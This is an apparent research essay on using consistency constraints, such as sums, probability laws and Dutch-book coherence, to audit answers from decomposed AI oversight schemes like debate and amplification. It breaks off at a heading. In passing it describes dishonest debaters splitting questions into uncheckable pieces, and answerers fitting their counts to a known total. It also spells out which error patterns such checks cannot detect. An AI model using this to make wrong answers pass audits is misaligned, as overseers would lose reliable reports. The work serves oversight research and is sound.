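# Using global consistency constraints to audit answers from decomposed AI oversight

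## Splitting a question into parts and checking the answers against the whole

Scalable oversight is the field of supervising AI systems on tasks that are too hard or too long for a person to check directly. Many of its methods use decomposition, in which a person or a program splits a hard question into subquestions whose answers together settle it, and a separate person or AI model answers each one. These answers must be consistent with each other. For example, regional counts must add up to the national count, and the chance that a train is late plus the chance that it is not must equal 100%. If the answers are inconsistent, an auditor can tell that at least one is wrong without having the ground truth (the correct answers). It is harder to determine how much more an auditor can learn from an inconsistency, and in particular whether it can reveal bias, which is error that leans in one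 direction and does not average out over repeated answers.

### Work that nobody can check directly

Ground truth is often easy to obtain. The rules of Go determine who won, and anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes progressively harder cases. A person can do some tasks, so a model can learn by copying the person. Other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip using awkward controls, are beyond the person's skill, but the person can recognize a good result. In still harder tasks, even a finished and explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find.

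Waiting for the outcome rarely solves this problem. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system, where each new data point on long-term results takes ten years to arrive. They describe tasks that one person can neither do nor judge as "beyond human scale".

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have since described a worse case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Some tasks lack clear criteria and human judgement on them is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about the safety of the next. Adding reviewers helps little if they share the flaw. Training can also make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for human approval will tend to keep the mistakes that reviewers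 miss.

Decomposition is supposed to help because people can check the smaller pieces and use those judgements to answer the main question. Bowkis and colleagues think this works as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't consider it settled how often that holds. Some pieces will still require judgements on which experts disagree. Combining the pieces is also difficult when their errors are related. For example, ten papers that all rest on one doubtful assumption are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers.

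Iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, builds decomposition into training. A person faces a hard question with several copies of the current model as assistants. The person asks the copies useful subquestions one at a time and, after a fixed number of rounds, writes a final answer. For the transit system, the subquestions might concern usefulness, cost and risk, with cost split further into construction, maintenance and disruption. The model then learns to produce the final answer in one step. That makes it a slightly better assistant, so the person and the new copies can manage slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program took the person's place on five toy problems, and the models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. Those experiments did not address whether people can split messy real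 questions this way.

In recursive debate, two AI models argue before a judge who knows less than either. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe the rules they had developed at OpenAI by the end of 2019. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims. The opponent raises objections, the debater concedes or contests each one, and a single contested objection becomes the topic of the next round. The judge rules on the last round, when the dispute should be very narrow, and that ruling decides the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a programming example in which one model writes a large change to some software and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The debate narrows to a single library call, then to whether the documentation matches the library version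 in use, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code. The method relies on the assumption, in the words of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but a dishonest debater can sometimes break an easy question into pieces that nobody can check.

Both proposals already contain small consistency checks. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a debater can question copies of the opponent that cannot communicate with one another, then show the judge any conflicting answers. In Christiano and colleagues' toy problems, the program that splits the question returns a question mark when the answers to its subquestions are inconsistent or inconclusive.

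### Four kinds of global constraint

A global constraint is a relation that the correct answers to several questions must jointly satisfy. The residual is the amount by which a set of answers violates the constraint. Four kinds of constraint matter here, and they differ in their source and in how strictly they hold.

Sums are the simplest constraints. If four districts make up a city, their populations add up to the city's population. This follows from how the districts are drawn, and it is exact as long as they leave nobody out and count nobody twice. The total itself may only be an estimate. *Small area benchmarked estimation under the basic unit level model* (Stefan and Hidiroglou, 2021) covers a standard problem in official statistics, where modelled estimates for small areas don't add up to a survey estimate for all of them together. The true values add up exactly, but the statistician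 has only an estimate of their sum, though it is one the profession trusts.

The rules of probability supply a second kind. The chance of rain and the chance of no rain make 100%. A less obvious case is the law of total probability, which Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used to test language models:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

If a machine has exactly one of three faults, the probability of an event X is the sum, over the three faults, of the probability of the fault times the probability of X given that fault. This relation follows from the axioms of probability and is exact as long as every answer is based on the same information. Two answerers who have read different news reports can violate it even if neither reasoned badly.

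Third, a direct answer should match the answer that someone assembles from the parts. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, ask a model who was First Lady when World War 2 ended. Then they ask it in steps: when the war ended, who was President at that time, who that President's wife was. The constraint comes from the meaning of the questions, and it is only as exact as the match in meaning. An answerer that replies "1945" to the first step has made no mistake, yet both Roosevelt and Truman held office that year, and the chain can end with the wrong wife. Comparing the two final answers also takes a rule for when different wordings count as the same. Bottman and colleagues use a score for overlapping words on some sets of questions and equality of values on another. (The law of total probability can serve as a check of this kind too, if one asks for P(X) directly and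 also computes it from the parts. There the recomposition is arithmetic and the trouble with wording mostly goes away.)

Counting agreements requires several answerers on the same items. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that if two judges give different grades to the same piece of work, they cannot both be right. On a yes-or-no test, two answerers who differ on three items have made exactly three errors between them on those items, whatever the subject of the test. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) generalizes this to equations that hold for every finite test with a fixed set of possible answers. The equations come from counting alone and are exact, provided each item has one correct answer. Human experts who compared chatbot outputs in one well-known collection agreed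 with one another about 80% of the time, and some of those comparisons may not meet this condition because there is no fact about which output was better.

### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

A residual that rounding or loose wording cannot explain shows that something is wrong. Identifying which answer is wrong takes more information, and working out the correct answer takes more still. People who propose consistency checks sometimes treat detecting an error as if it were enough to correct it.

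Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm for AI judges can detect that at least one judge falls below a minimum accuracy set by the user, but not which one. It goes off only when no possible set of correct answers would let all the judges reach that minimum, so it never gives a false alarm. It does not go off if all the judges make the same mistake. Potash found a similar limit when comparing a model's direct and recomposed probabilities, because the size of the gap between them does not show which is further from the truth. When the gap was large, the direct probability was usually worse for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the recomposed one tended to be worse for Claude Haiku 5.5.

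Further questions can sometimes locate an error. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some large number x, and how many lie below half of x. Subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If Alice's first figure is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and her opponent Bob, who can do the computation, picks out that half. Alice then splits it in turn. For a range of a million numbers, about twenty splits lead to a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Alice's figures always add up, because one half's count comes from subtraction, so the judge never sees a residual. The addition rule guarantees only that a false total leaves a false part somewhere. Bob uses his own knowledge to find that part, and the final test checks one number against ground truth.

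Correction is the easiest of the three to do badly, because you can make the parts match the total without finding the error. Statisticians call it benchmarking when they adjust estimates for the parts to agree with a trusted total. Suppose three departments report spending of 40, 30 and 30 million against an audited total of 90 million. Multiplying each figure by 0.9 gives 36, 27 and 27, which removes the residual. But if the first department overstated its spending by 10 million and the others reported correctly, all three adjusted figures are wrong. *AS 1105*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on audit evidence, instead requires auditors of listed companies in the United States to perform whatever further procedures are needed to resolve a conflict between two sources.

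### Coherence and accuracy

A set of answers is coherent when it satisfies all the constraints at once. For probabilities, this means that a single probability distribution could produce all of them. A forecaster can be fully coherent but very inaccurate, because coherence depends only on how the answers relate to each other, not on how well they match the world.

Forecasts can be coherent and still very inaccurate. In a city where it rains on one day in ten and half the days are windy, a forecaster might put the chance of rain at 90% for windy days, 70% for calm days and 80% when the wind is unknown, and the chance of a dry day at 20%. These figures are coherent because 80 and 20 add up to 100, and 80 is the average of 90 and 70. But a steady forecast of 80% has a Brier score of 0.58. This score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded as 0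 or 1, so lower is better. A colleague who says 10% for rain and 85% for a dry day is incoherent by five percentage points but scores 0.09 on rain.

Potash's test shows the same gap between coherence and accuracy, though a milder one. Its questions have exact answers, so accuracy can be measured directly. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most coherent of seven models, with direct and recomposed answers that differed by 0.08 on average in log-odds, but its direct answers missed the true probabilities by 0.34. Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points.

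### External and stated totals

When the constraint is a sum, the source of the total matters a lot. The total can be external, meaning it is known independently of the answerers, for instance from an audited count, or stated, meaning an answerer gave it when asked.

Official statisticians have long worked with a similar distinction. Bell, Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Benchmarking Small Area Estimators*, contrast totals from another survey or a census with totals from the same survey data as the parts. In their example, many small businesses have annual accounts but no monthly ones at hand, so they report rough monthly figures, and an annual census can make the monthly estimates more accurate. A total from the same survey data contains the same misreporting as the parts, and Bell and colleagues conclude that forcing the parts to agree with it cannot be expected to reduce such errors.

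The same argument applies almost unchanged to AI answerers. A model that overlooks vaguely worded complaints when counting them city by city will probably also overlook them when counting for the whole country. The parts then match the stated total, but every number is too low. Asking a different model for the total would help, but perhaps only a little, since Bowkis and colleagues expect models with common training data to make many of the same mistakes. For company accounts, the PCAOB likewise says that evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and that gathering more poor evidence does not make up for its quality.

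A mismatch with an exact external total means that the parts must contain an error, whereas a mismatch with a stated total could also come from an error in the total. Stated totals are still worth asking for, since they take little effort to get and a mismatch can reveal careless or unstable answers. But external totals can have survey error of their own, and Bell and colleagues show that forcing the parts to match such a total reduces the parts' error only if it is a better estimate of the true total than the sum of the parts was. An auditor also has to check that the external total measures the same thing as the parts.

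### A running example

A company operates in four regions and wants to know how many safety incidents each had last year. The true numbers are 300 in the North, 270 in the South, 230 in the East and 200 in the West, but nobody at the company knows them. Finding them would mean reading a year of written reports and working out where each incident took place, so the company asks a separate answerer to count each region's incidents. It does have an external total of 1,000, because its auditors counted the numbered case files without sorting them by region. The checker sees the four reported counts and the total.

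## Theory of sums: which errors a known total can reveal

Suppose the company's four answerers report 330, 297, 253 and 220 incidents. These add up to 1,100, but the auditors' total is 1,000, so at least one count is wrong. Every count is 10% too high, but the checker would see the same excess of 100 if the North had reported 400 instead of 300 and the other three regions had counted correctly. Some linear algebra shows which errors a total can reveal and how far the checker can safely correct the counts.

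### What the residual contains

Write the list of answers as $y$ and the list of correct answers as $\mu$. Each answer differs from the correct one by a bias $b$ and by noise $e$, which, unlike bias, averages out over repetitions:

$$y = \mu + b + e$$

A matrix $A$ holds the constraints, one per row, and a list $c$ holds the known totals, so the correct answers satisfy $A\mu = c$. For the company, $A$ is the single row (1 1 1 1) and $c$ is 1,000. The residual is then

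$$r = Ay - c = A(\mu + b + e) - c = Ab + Ae$$

The correct answers cancel, so the checker can compute the residual without knowing them. Most of the bias can cancel too. Averaging the residuals over many repetitions shrinks the noise term towards zero and leaves $Ab$. Any bias with $Ab = 0$ is therefore an undetectable error, however many times the checker repeats the exercise.

A single total cannot reveal a bias whose entries sum to zero. If the North overcounts by 50 and the South undercounts by 50, the reports are 350, 220, 230 and 200, which still add up to 1,000. This could easily happen by accident, for example if an answerer assigned incidents near the border to the wrong region.

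With $n$ answers and $p$ independent constraints, $n - p$ independent patterns of bias are undetectable. The company has four answers and one constraint, so three of the four independent patterns are undetectable. The total reveals only the average bias across regions, which is 25 in both opening examples. The remaining biases are +5, +2, −2 and −5 when every region overcounts by 10%, and +75, −25, −25 and −25 when the North alone is wrong.

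A stated total is a fifth answer, and the constraint becomes "the four counts minus the total equal zero". If whoever gives the total also counts 10% too many, the total comes to 1,100 and the residual vanishes. In general, if every answer is too high by the same fraction $\alpha$, then $b = \alpha\mu$ and

$$Ab = \alpha A\mu = \alpha c$$

With the external total, $\alpha c$ is 10% of 1,000, or 100. When every term in the constraints is an answer, $c$ is zero, so a shared proportional bias of any size leaves no residual. Adding more constraints of the same kind would not help, because the checker needs at least one outside number to set the scale.

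### How large a residual noise can explain

Even unbiased answers will rarely add up exactly, so the checker has to decide whether a residual is larger than noise would produce. This depends on $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the noise, which holds the variance of each answer's noise and the covariance of each pair. If the noise is normally distributed and there is no bias, the statistic

$$T = r'(A\Sigma A')^{-1}r$$

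follows a chi-squared distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom, one for each independent constraint. (The prime marks a transpose. The checker has to drop redundant constraints first, because otherwise the matrix in the middle has no inverse.) A bias with $Ab \neq 0$ tends to make $T$ larger.

With one total, $T$ is the squared residual divided by its variance. Suppose each regional count has independent noise with a standard deviation of 20. The sum of four counts then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4} \times 20 = 40$, so a residual of 100 is 2.5 standard deviations and $T$ is 6.25. Noise alone would push $T$ above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the checker has good reason to suspect a bias. However, 100 is the average residual that a 10% overcount would produce, and noise can make the actual residual larger or smaller. A checker who applies the 5% cut-off will therefore detect this bias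 only about seven times in ten.

The checker can't set $\Sigma$ from the residual under test, because a large enough variance makes any residual look ordinary. Engineers have long used the same test on chemical plants, where the flows into a vessel must equal the flows out. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, treat $\Sigma$ as known. They consider this realistic for a plant that runs steadily, because engineers can estimate $\Sigma$ from the spread of readings within many short periods. For an AI answerer, the checker could ask the same question several times and measure the spread of the answers. This spread rightly excludes any mistake that the model repeats every time, since that is bias.

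The covariances matter as much as the variances. If each pair among $k$ counts has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their sum is

$$k\sigma^2\,[1 + (k-1)\rho]$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each count. With four counts and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the sum rises from 40 to 63, and the residual of 100 is only 1.6 standard deviations. A checker who wrongly assumed independence would raise a false alarm in about one unbiased year out of five, instead of one in twenty. Positive correlation is plausible when one model does all the counting, since it may read "incident" broadly on one occasion and narrowly on the next. Negative correlation is also possible. Random mistakes about which side of a border an incident belongs to raise one count and lower another, so they make the sum less noisy than the separate counts suggest. Tamhane and Mah say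 that it is far from clear how to estimate $\Sigma$ well when successive readings are themselves correlated.

### More parts make a shared bias clearer and a single error fainter

Suppose $k$ answerers each have independent noise $\sigma$ and the same bias $\delta$. The biases add up to $k\delta$, but the noise in the sum grows only as $\sqrt{k}\,\sigma$. The expected residual, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

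$$\frac{k\delta}{\sqrt{k}\,\sigma} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,\delta}{\sigma}$$

If only one answerer has the bias $\delta$, the expected residual is $\delta/(\sqrt{k}\,\sigma)$ standard deviations. For a company with 16 regions, an average overcount of 25 per region produces an expected residual of 5 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for four regions. An error of 100 in only one region produces 2.5 standard deviations with four regions but 1.25 with 16. With 100 regions it would produce 0.5, and the checker would have almost no chance of noticing it.

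This looks encouraging for AI oversight because copies of one model probably share their biases, but their noise may also be correlated, which limits the benefit of adding parts. As $k$ grows, the expected residual approaches but never exceeds $\delta/(\sigma\sqrt{\rho})$ standard deviations. With a bias of 25, noise of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, this limit is about 1.8, so the expected residual stays below the usual cut-off of 1.96 however many answerers take part.

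The formulas also assume that $\delta$ and $\sigma$ stay the same as $k$ grows, which is true of a company with more regions but not of a finer split of the same company. If the checker divides the four regions into 16 districts, a 10% overcount still adds up to 100 incidents, so only a change in the noise can make it easier or harder to detect. If each district count is as noisy as a regional count was, the noise in the sum doubles and the bias is harder to detect. If the noise variance shrinks in proportion to the counts, the finer split does not affect the test.

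### Crossed totals

A single total gives no hint about which region is wrong. Totals that cut across one another can. Suppose North and South belong to one subsidiary and East and West to another, while North and East use an old reporting form and South and West a new one. The auditors have one register that counts case files by subsidiary and another that counts them by form, and they can't match the entries in the two. The correct counts, which the checker doesn't have, fit inside the known totals like this:

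| | Old form | New form | Known total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subsidiary | North 300 | South 270 | 570 |
| Second subsidiary | East 230 | West 200 | 430 |
| Known total | 530 | 470 | 1,000 |

If the North reports 400 and the others are right, the totals for the first subsidiary and the old form are both 100 too high, and the other two totals balance. Only the North belongs to both failing groups, so the checker can locate the error and work out the correct count.

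This reasoning assumes there is only one error. Overcounts of 50 in the North, South and East with an undercount of 50 in the West would leave the same residuals as the single error. The earlier pair of errors, +50 in the North and −50 in the South, is now detectable because the old-form sum is 50 too high and the new-form sum is 50 too low. But the same errors in the East and West would leave identical residuals, so the checker can tell that something is wrong but not where.

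Errors of +50 in the North, −50 in the South, −50 in the East and +50 in the West remain undetectable, because every row and column contains one overcount and an equal undercount. This is the only undetectable pattern for the four answers, since the row totals and the column totals both add up to 1,000 and the four totals therefore provide only three independent constraints. Larger tables have many more such patterns. A table with 10 rows and 10 columns has 100 cells and 19 independent totals, so 81 independent patterns of bias are undetectable.

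If the auditors also knew the combined count for North and West, the last pattern in the small table would show up as an excess of 100. But the five totals would then determine all four counts, and the company would no longer need the answerers. More generally, if a set of linear constraints leaves no bias undetectable, the checker can solve the equations for the correct answers directly. An audit by totals is therefore useful only when the totals leave some of the answers undetermined, which always makes some possible errors undetectable.

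### Correcting the counts

Least squares corrects a set of answers by making the smallest change, in total squared distance, that satisfies the constraints. The corrected answers are

$$\tilde{y} = y - A'(AA')^{-1}r$$

With one total and $k$ parts, this means subtracting $r/k$ from each part. For the company, the checker subtracts 25 from every count.

If the total is true, this correction never increases the total squared error. All the sets of answers that satisfy $Ax = c$ form a flat surface. The correct answers $\mu$ lie on it, and $\tilde{y}$ is the point on it nearest to the original answers $y$. The change $y - \tilde{y}$ has the form $A'\lambda$ for some list of numbers $\lambda$, and multiplying it by $\tilde{y} - \mu$ gives

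$$\lambda'A(\tilde{y} - \mu) = \lambda'(c - c) = 0$$

so the two are perpendicular. The points $y$, $\tilde{y}$ and $\mu$ therefore form a right triangle, and by Pythagoras

$$\|y - \mu\|^2 = \|y - \tilde{y}\|^2 + \|\tilde{y} - \mu\|^2$$

The left side is the squared error before the correction, and the last term is the squared error after it. The difference is the squared size of the correction, which is never negative. The proof doesn't depend on how the errors arose, so it covers bias as well as noise. Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Forecast reconciliation*, proved results of this kind for forecasts that have to add up.

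Applied to the two opening examples, the correction gives very different results:

| | Every region 10% too high | North alone 100 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Reported counts | 330, 297, 253, 220 | 400, 270, 230, 200 |
| Corrected counts | 305, 272, 228, 195 | 375, 245, 205, 175 |
| Squared error before | 2,558 | 10,000 |
| Squared error after | 58 | 7,500 |

The squared error falls by 2,500 in both cases, because with one total the reduction is always $r^2/k$. When the bias is spread across regions, that is nearly all of the error. When the North alone is wrong, three quarters of the error remains and the correction makes three correct counts wrong. The guarantee applies only to the sum of squared errors, so individual answers can get worse. The checker can't tell from one total which case applies, since the residual is 100 and $T$ is 6.25 in both.

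Least squares would do better with the crossed totals. It would change the counts in the second case to 325, 245, 205 and 225, reducing the squared error to 2,500, but it would still make the same three correct counts wrong. A checker who is confident that only one answer is wrong should replace the North's count and keep the others.

The guarantee also fails if the total is wrong. Suppose the $k$ parts add up to $s$ more than the truth and the total used for the correction is off by $u$. Forcing the parts to match the total changes the squared error by $(u^2 - s^2)/k$, so the correction helps only if the total is more accurate than the sum of the parts, as Bell and colleagues found. If four correct counts add up to 1,000 but the stated total is 1,100, the correction adds 25 to each count and raises the squared error from 0 to 2,500.

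Finally, the surface has to be flat. When an answerer supplies all of the probabilities, the law of total probability multiplies one answer by another, so the constraint is curved. Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025), in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, show that moving to the nearest point still always helps if the surface curves away from the original answers in every direction. If it curves towards them, moving to the nearest point can make the answers worse. Their example is a quantity and its square, which together trace a parabola. Someone who predicts each by its own past average always lands on or inside the parabola, because the average of the squares is at least the square of the average, and the guarantee fails inside it. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025) offers a partial replacement for the guarantee, a ball within which the true values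 must lie for the correction to be sure of helping.

### Balancing the national accounts

Economists met this problem when they first tried to measure whole economies. A country's income, output and expenditure are in principle equal, but statisticians estimate them from different sources and get different figures. Stone, Champernowne and Meade (1942), in *The Precision of National Income Estimates*, proposed reconciling the figures by least squares. In a passage quoted by Baranzini and Marangoni (2015), in *Richard Stone*, they consider three independent estimates. If there is no reason to trust one more than another, the best figure for all three is their simple average. If one is much more reliable, it should get more weight.

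For a full set of accounts, this gives a weighted form of the correction, $\tilde{y} = y - \Sigma A'(A\Sigma A')^{-1}r$. When the errors are independent and there is one total, the correction divides the residual among the parts in proportion to their variances. Forecasters now use the same formula to reconcile forecasts of parts and totals.

Pythagoras's theorem now guarantees only that the correction won't increase the squared error when each error is weighted in proportion to its assumed reliability. The ordinary squared error can still increase. Suppose the checker believes that the North's count has a standard deviation of 40 and the others 20, but the South has actually overcounted by 100 and the rest are right. The formula takes 57 from the North and 14 from each of the others, and the ordinary squared error rises from 10,000 to about 11,000.

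Good weights therefore matter, and economists have struggled to find them. Egginton (1990), in *A Monte Carlo study of alternative approaches to balancing the national accounts*, reports that most studies relied on official statisticians' judgements of their own data. One set of grades had only three levels: errors under 3%, between 3% and 10%, and above 10%. Britain's Central Statistical Office later asked its compilers for a range that would contain the true value with 90% probability, but some compilers are more pessimistic than others. One economist balanced Australia's accounts using British reliability figures. Most studies also set the covariances to zero for lack of published estimates. Despite these gaps, *A Balanced System of National Accounts for the United Kingdom* (1984) used subjective reliabilities to apply the method to 262 accounts for 1975.

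Bias is harder to deal with than the choice of weights. Stone recalled that the statistician James Durbin had extended the method to systematic errors in the 1940s, but Durbin never published the work. Egginton tested the effect of bias by simulation at the Bank of England. The simulation started from simplified British accounts that balanced exactly, added random errors and a known bias to each figure, balanced the result, and repeated this 500 times with new random errors. Egginton compared three ways of setting the weights. With bias present, the average balanced figure differed significantly from the true one for at least 60 of 69 quantities under all three. Each additional £1 million of bias in a figure was associated with £0.97 million to £1.03 million more average error after balancing. On average, balancing did not improve on the raw accounts.

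That result fits the algebra. Egginton's system had 64 variables and 13 constraints, which leaves 51 independent patterns of bias undetectable. Balancing can therefore reduce the total squared error a little while leaving most of the bias in place. Without the added bias, the method that used subjective weights recovered the true values on average. Egginton also tried to estimate the bias from the data and subtract it before balancing. This raised the number of quantities that passed the test from 5 to 12, but for one quarter it estimated the bias in gross domestic product at about three times its true size.

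Angus Deaton, in *Stone, John Richard Nicholas (1913–1991)*, points out that matching every payment with a receipt in national accounts is useful only because statisticians fill in each account independently. If they copied a figure from one account into another, the two entries would always agree. Similarly, an AI answerer's counts would always match a known total if it saw the total and adjusted them to fit.

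### Finding a faulty meter

Chemical engineers arrived at the same equations for meters instead of answerers, and they usually have more constraints per measurement than Egginton did. Mah, Stanley and Downing (1976) report in their abstract that reconciliation cut the total absolute error by 42 to 60% in a network with 61 streams and 32 nodes. Engineers also want to know which meter to repair, so they have put more effort than economists into locating gross errors, which are large errors from broken or badly calibrated instruments.

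Tamhane and Mah illustrate the methods on a unit with two pipes in and two pipes out, using data that Ripps published in 1965. Each stream carries three chemicals in known proportions, which gives three balance equations for four flow readings. $T$ is 8.46, just above the 5% cut-off of 7.81 for three degrees of freedom, so a gross error is likely.

One way to locate the error is to discard each reading in turn, recompute $T$, and compare it with a cut-off of 5.99. $T$ is still above the cut-off without the first reading (7.30) or the fourth (8.44), but falls below it without the second (0.96) or the third (1.57). Another way is to correct all four readings by weighted least squares and compare each adjustment with its own standard deviation. The adjustments to the second and third readings are 2.73 and 2.62 standard deviations, above a cut-off of 2.49 that allows for testing four meters at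 once. The other two are 1.08 and 0.13. Both methods therefore suggest that the second and third meters are at fault. Engineers who tested the three balance equations one at a time would have found nothing unusual, because the errors in these two readings nearly cancel.

If the engineers had known only that total inflow equals total outflow, all four meters would have had the same score of 0.625, too low to suggest any error, let alone locate one. Tamhane and Mah prove that two meters get equal scores when their columns in $A$ are multiples of each other. This is true of the company's single total, where all four columns are the number 1. In the table with crossed totals, no two columns are multiples of each other, which is why the checker could trace a lone error to the North.

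Facts from outside the equations can sometimes settle a tie. A larger example is an ammonia plant with eight readings, where the hydrogen readings at the inlet and after the separator both score 3.92, and discarding either brings $T$ down to 0.29. But if the engineers discard the separator reading, the remaining data imply an impossible hydrogen flow of −273 moles per second there. Tamhane and Mah therefore blame the inlet meter, which read 89 when the rest of the data imply about 98. They also suspect the nitrogen reading at the inlet. When they leave out three equations that describe how one unit divides its contents, the same faulty data pass all the tests, and the only remaining sign of error is a small negative flow.

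These methods can miss some faults and misattribute others. If every meter in the plant read 10% high, all the balances would still hold, just as the company's counts agreed with an inflated stated total. A leak makes a balance equation false even when every meter is accurate, so engineers who trust the equation may look for a broken meter that doesn't exist. *Detecting Gross Errors for Steady State Systems* (2009) assumes that no algorithm can identify gross errors exactly in practice, and proposes that software list the most plausible alternative explanations alongside its best guess.

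## Theory of probabilities and votes: what inconsistency proves

A total is a good check on a set of counts only if it comes from outside the set. For probabilities, the total is already known, because the chances of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. If an answerer overstates every probability by 10%, the chances of rain and of no rain add up to 1.1, so the auditor can detect the error without an outside figure. Probabilities must also satisfy inequalities as well as equations. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives an example from weather forecasting, where the chance of a warm day plus the chance of a rainy day, minus the chance of a day that is both, cannot exceed 1. With many related questions, an auditor who checks such conditions one at a time may overlook some. A theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 replaces these separate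 checks with a single test.

### De Finetti's theorem

The test treats each stated probability as a price. If a model gives an event probability $p$, a bettor can buy from the model, or sell to it, a ticket priced at $p$ that pays 1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of these bets on which the model loses money whatever happens. By de Finetti's theorem, the probabilities stated for a finite set of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists.

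Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose a single probability distribution produces all the stated probabilities. Under that distribution, every ticket is worth its price on average, so any combination of bets has an expected gain of zero and therefore cannot win in every case. The other half is that if no distribution fits the answers, some combination of bets is sure to win.

Philosophers disagree about whether this makes incoherent beliefs irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that a person can refuse to bet, and that a bookmaker could also reverse the bets and give that person a sure gain. An auditor can ignore this dispute, because nobody places the bets and the auditor uses them only to measure how inconsistent the answers are.

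### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. They first list the atoms, which are the finest outcomes that the events can distinguish. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if atom $j$ belongs to event $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $b_i$ be the stake on event $i$, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The measure is

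$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The sum is the bettor's profit if atom $j$ occurs, the minimum picks the worst case, and the maximum picks the best stakes. Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could multiply any sure profit indefinitely. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

In one of their examples, a model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for 0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands in either narrow range, the bettor collects a third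 and pays out a third. If it lands anywhere else, no ticket pays out. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference of about 0.011.

The same number is also a distance. The minimax theorem, which lets the maximum and the minimum change places, gives

$$\ell(p) = \min_\pi\ \max_i\ |(M\pi)_i - p_i|$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all probability distributions on the atoms and $M\pi$ lists the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to the events. Once someone has fixed $\pi$, the bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the event with the largest gap. The guaranteed profit therefore equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of answers, measured by the largest change to any one answer. In the example, the first two probabilities have to rise by 0.011 and the third has to fall by 0.011.

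The probabilities that the evidence supports are coherent, so they are at least as far from the model's answers as the nearest coherent set is. This means at least one of the answers must be wrong by 0.011 or more, though the auditor can't tell which one. Rounding cannot explain an error of this size. The model gave four decimal places, so rounding moves each answer by at most 0.00005 and can create a profit of no more than that.

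Random noise in the answers does not average out of the profit, because the profit is never negative. Suppose a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1.02 half the time and 0.98 the other half. Each pair allows a profit of 0.01, but the average answers are coherent. An auditor who wants evidence of bias should therefore average the answers first and then compute the profit. Any profit that remains after many repetitions is a lower bound on the largest bias in any one answer.

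The bound gets weaker when the same gap is spread over more answers. If the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.05, at least one is wrong by 0.025 or more. If the probabilities of ten exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility add up to 1.05, at least one is wrong by 0.005 or more.

### An exhaustive test of coherence

Andrews (2026) emphasizes in *Revealed Rationality* that the test is exhaustive. If the largest guaranteed profit is zero, some probability distribution produces all the answers. Every probability distribution obeys every rule of probability, so no further coherence test on the same answers can find a fault.

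Tests of selected rules do not have this property. Suppose the company with four regions asks how likely each region is to have had more incidents than any other, and the answers for the North, South and East are 0.4 each. At most one region can come first, so an auditor might check that no two of the probabilities add up to more than 1. Every pair adds up to 0.8 and passes, but all three add up to 1.2. The linear program finds the problem because a bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each of these three regions collects 0.4 and pays out at most 0.33.

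The test is exhaustive only for the questions asked. Adding a question can raise the profit but never lower it, so a model that passes on 14 questions may fail when a fifteenth is added. The auditor also has to know how the events are logically related. Andrews and Sarkar know this because they built their events from ranges of returns. These relations are harder to determine for subquestions in ordinary language, and an auditor who wrongly assumes that two events exclude each other may find Dutch books against consistent answers. The number of atoms can also become unmanageable, since 20 unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a million combinations.

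Answers that pass the test can still be badly wrong, like the coherent forecast of 80% for rain in a dry city. Andrews and Sarkar divide the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. Four probabilities that add up to 1 determine all 14 answers, so coherent answers have only three free numbers. The test checks the other 11 dimensions thoroughly, but it cannot check these three numbers, which are the whole content of the forecast. If a model wrongly moves 10 percentage points from the outer ranges to the middle ones, consistently across all 14 answers, the test cannot detect the error, even with more questions about the same four ranges.

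### Every incoherent forecast has a better coherent rival

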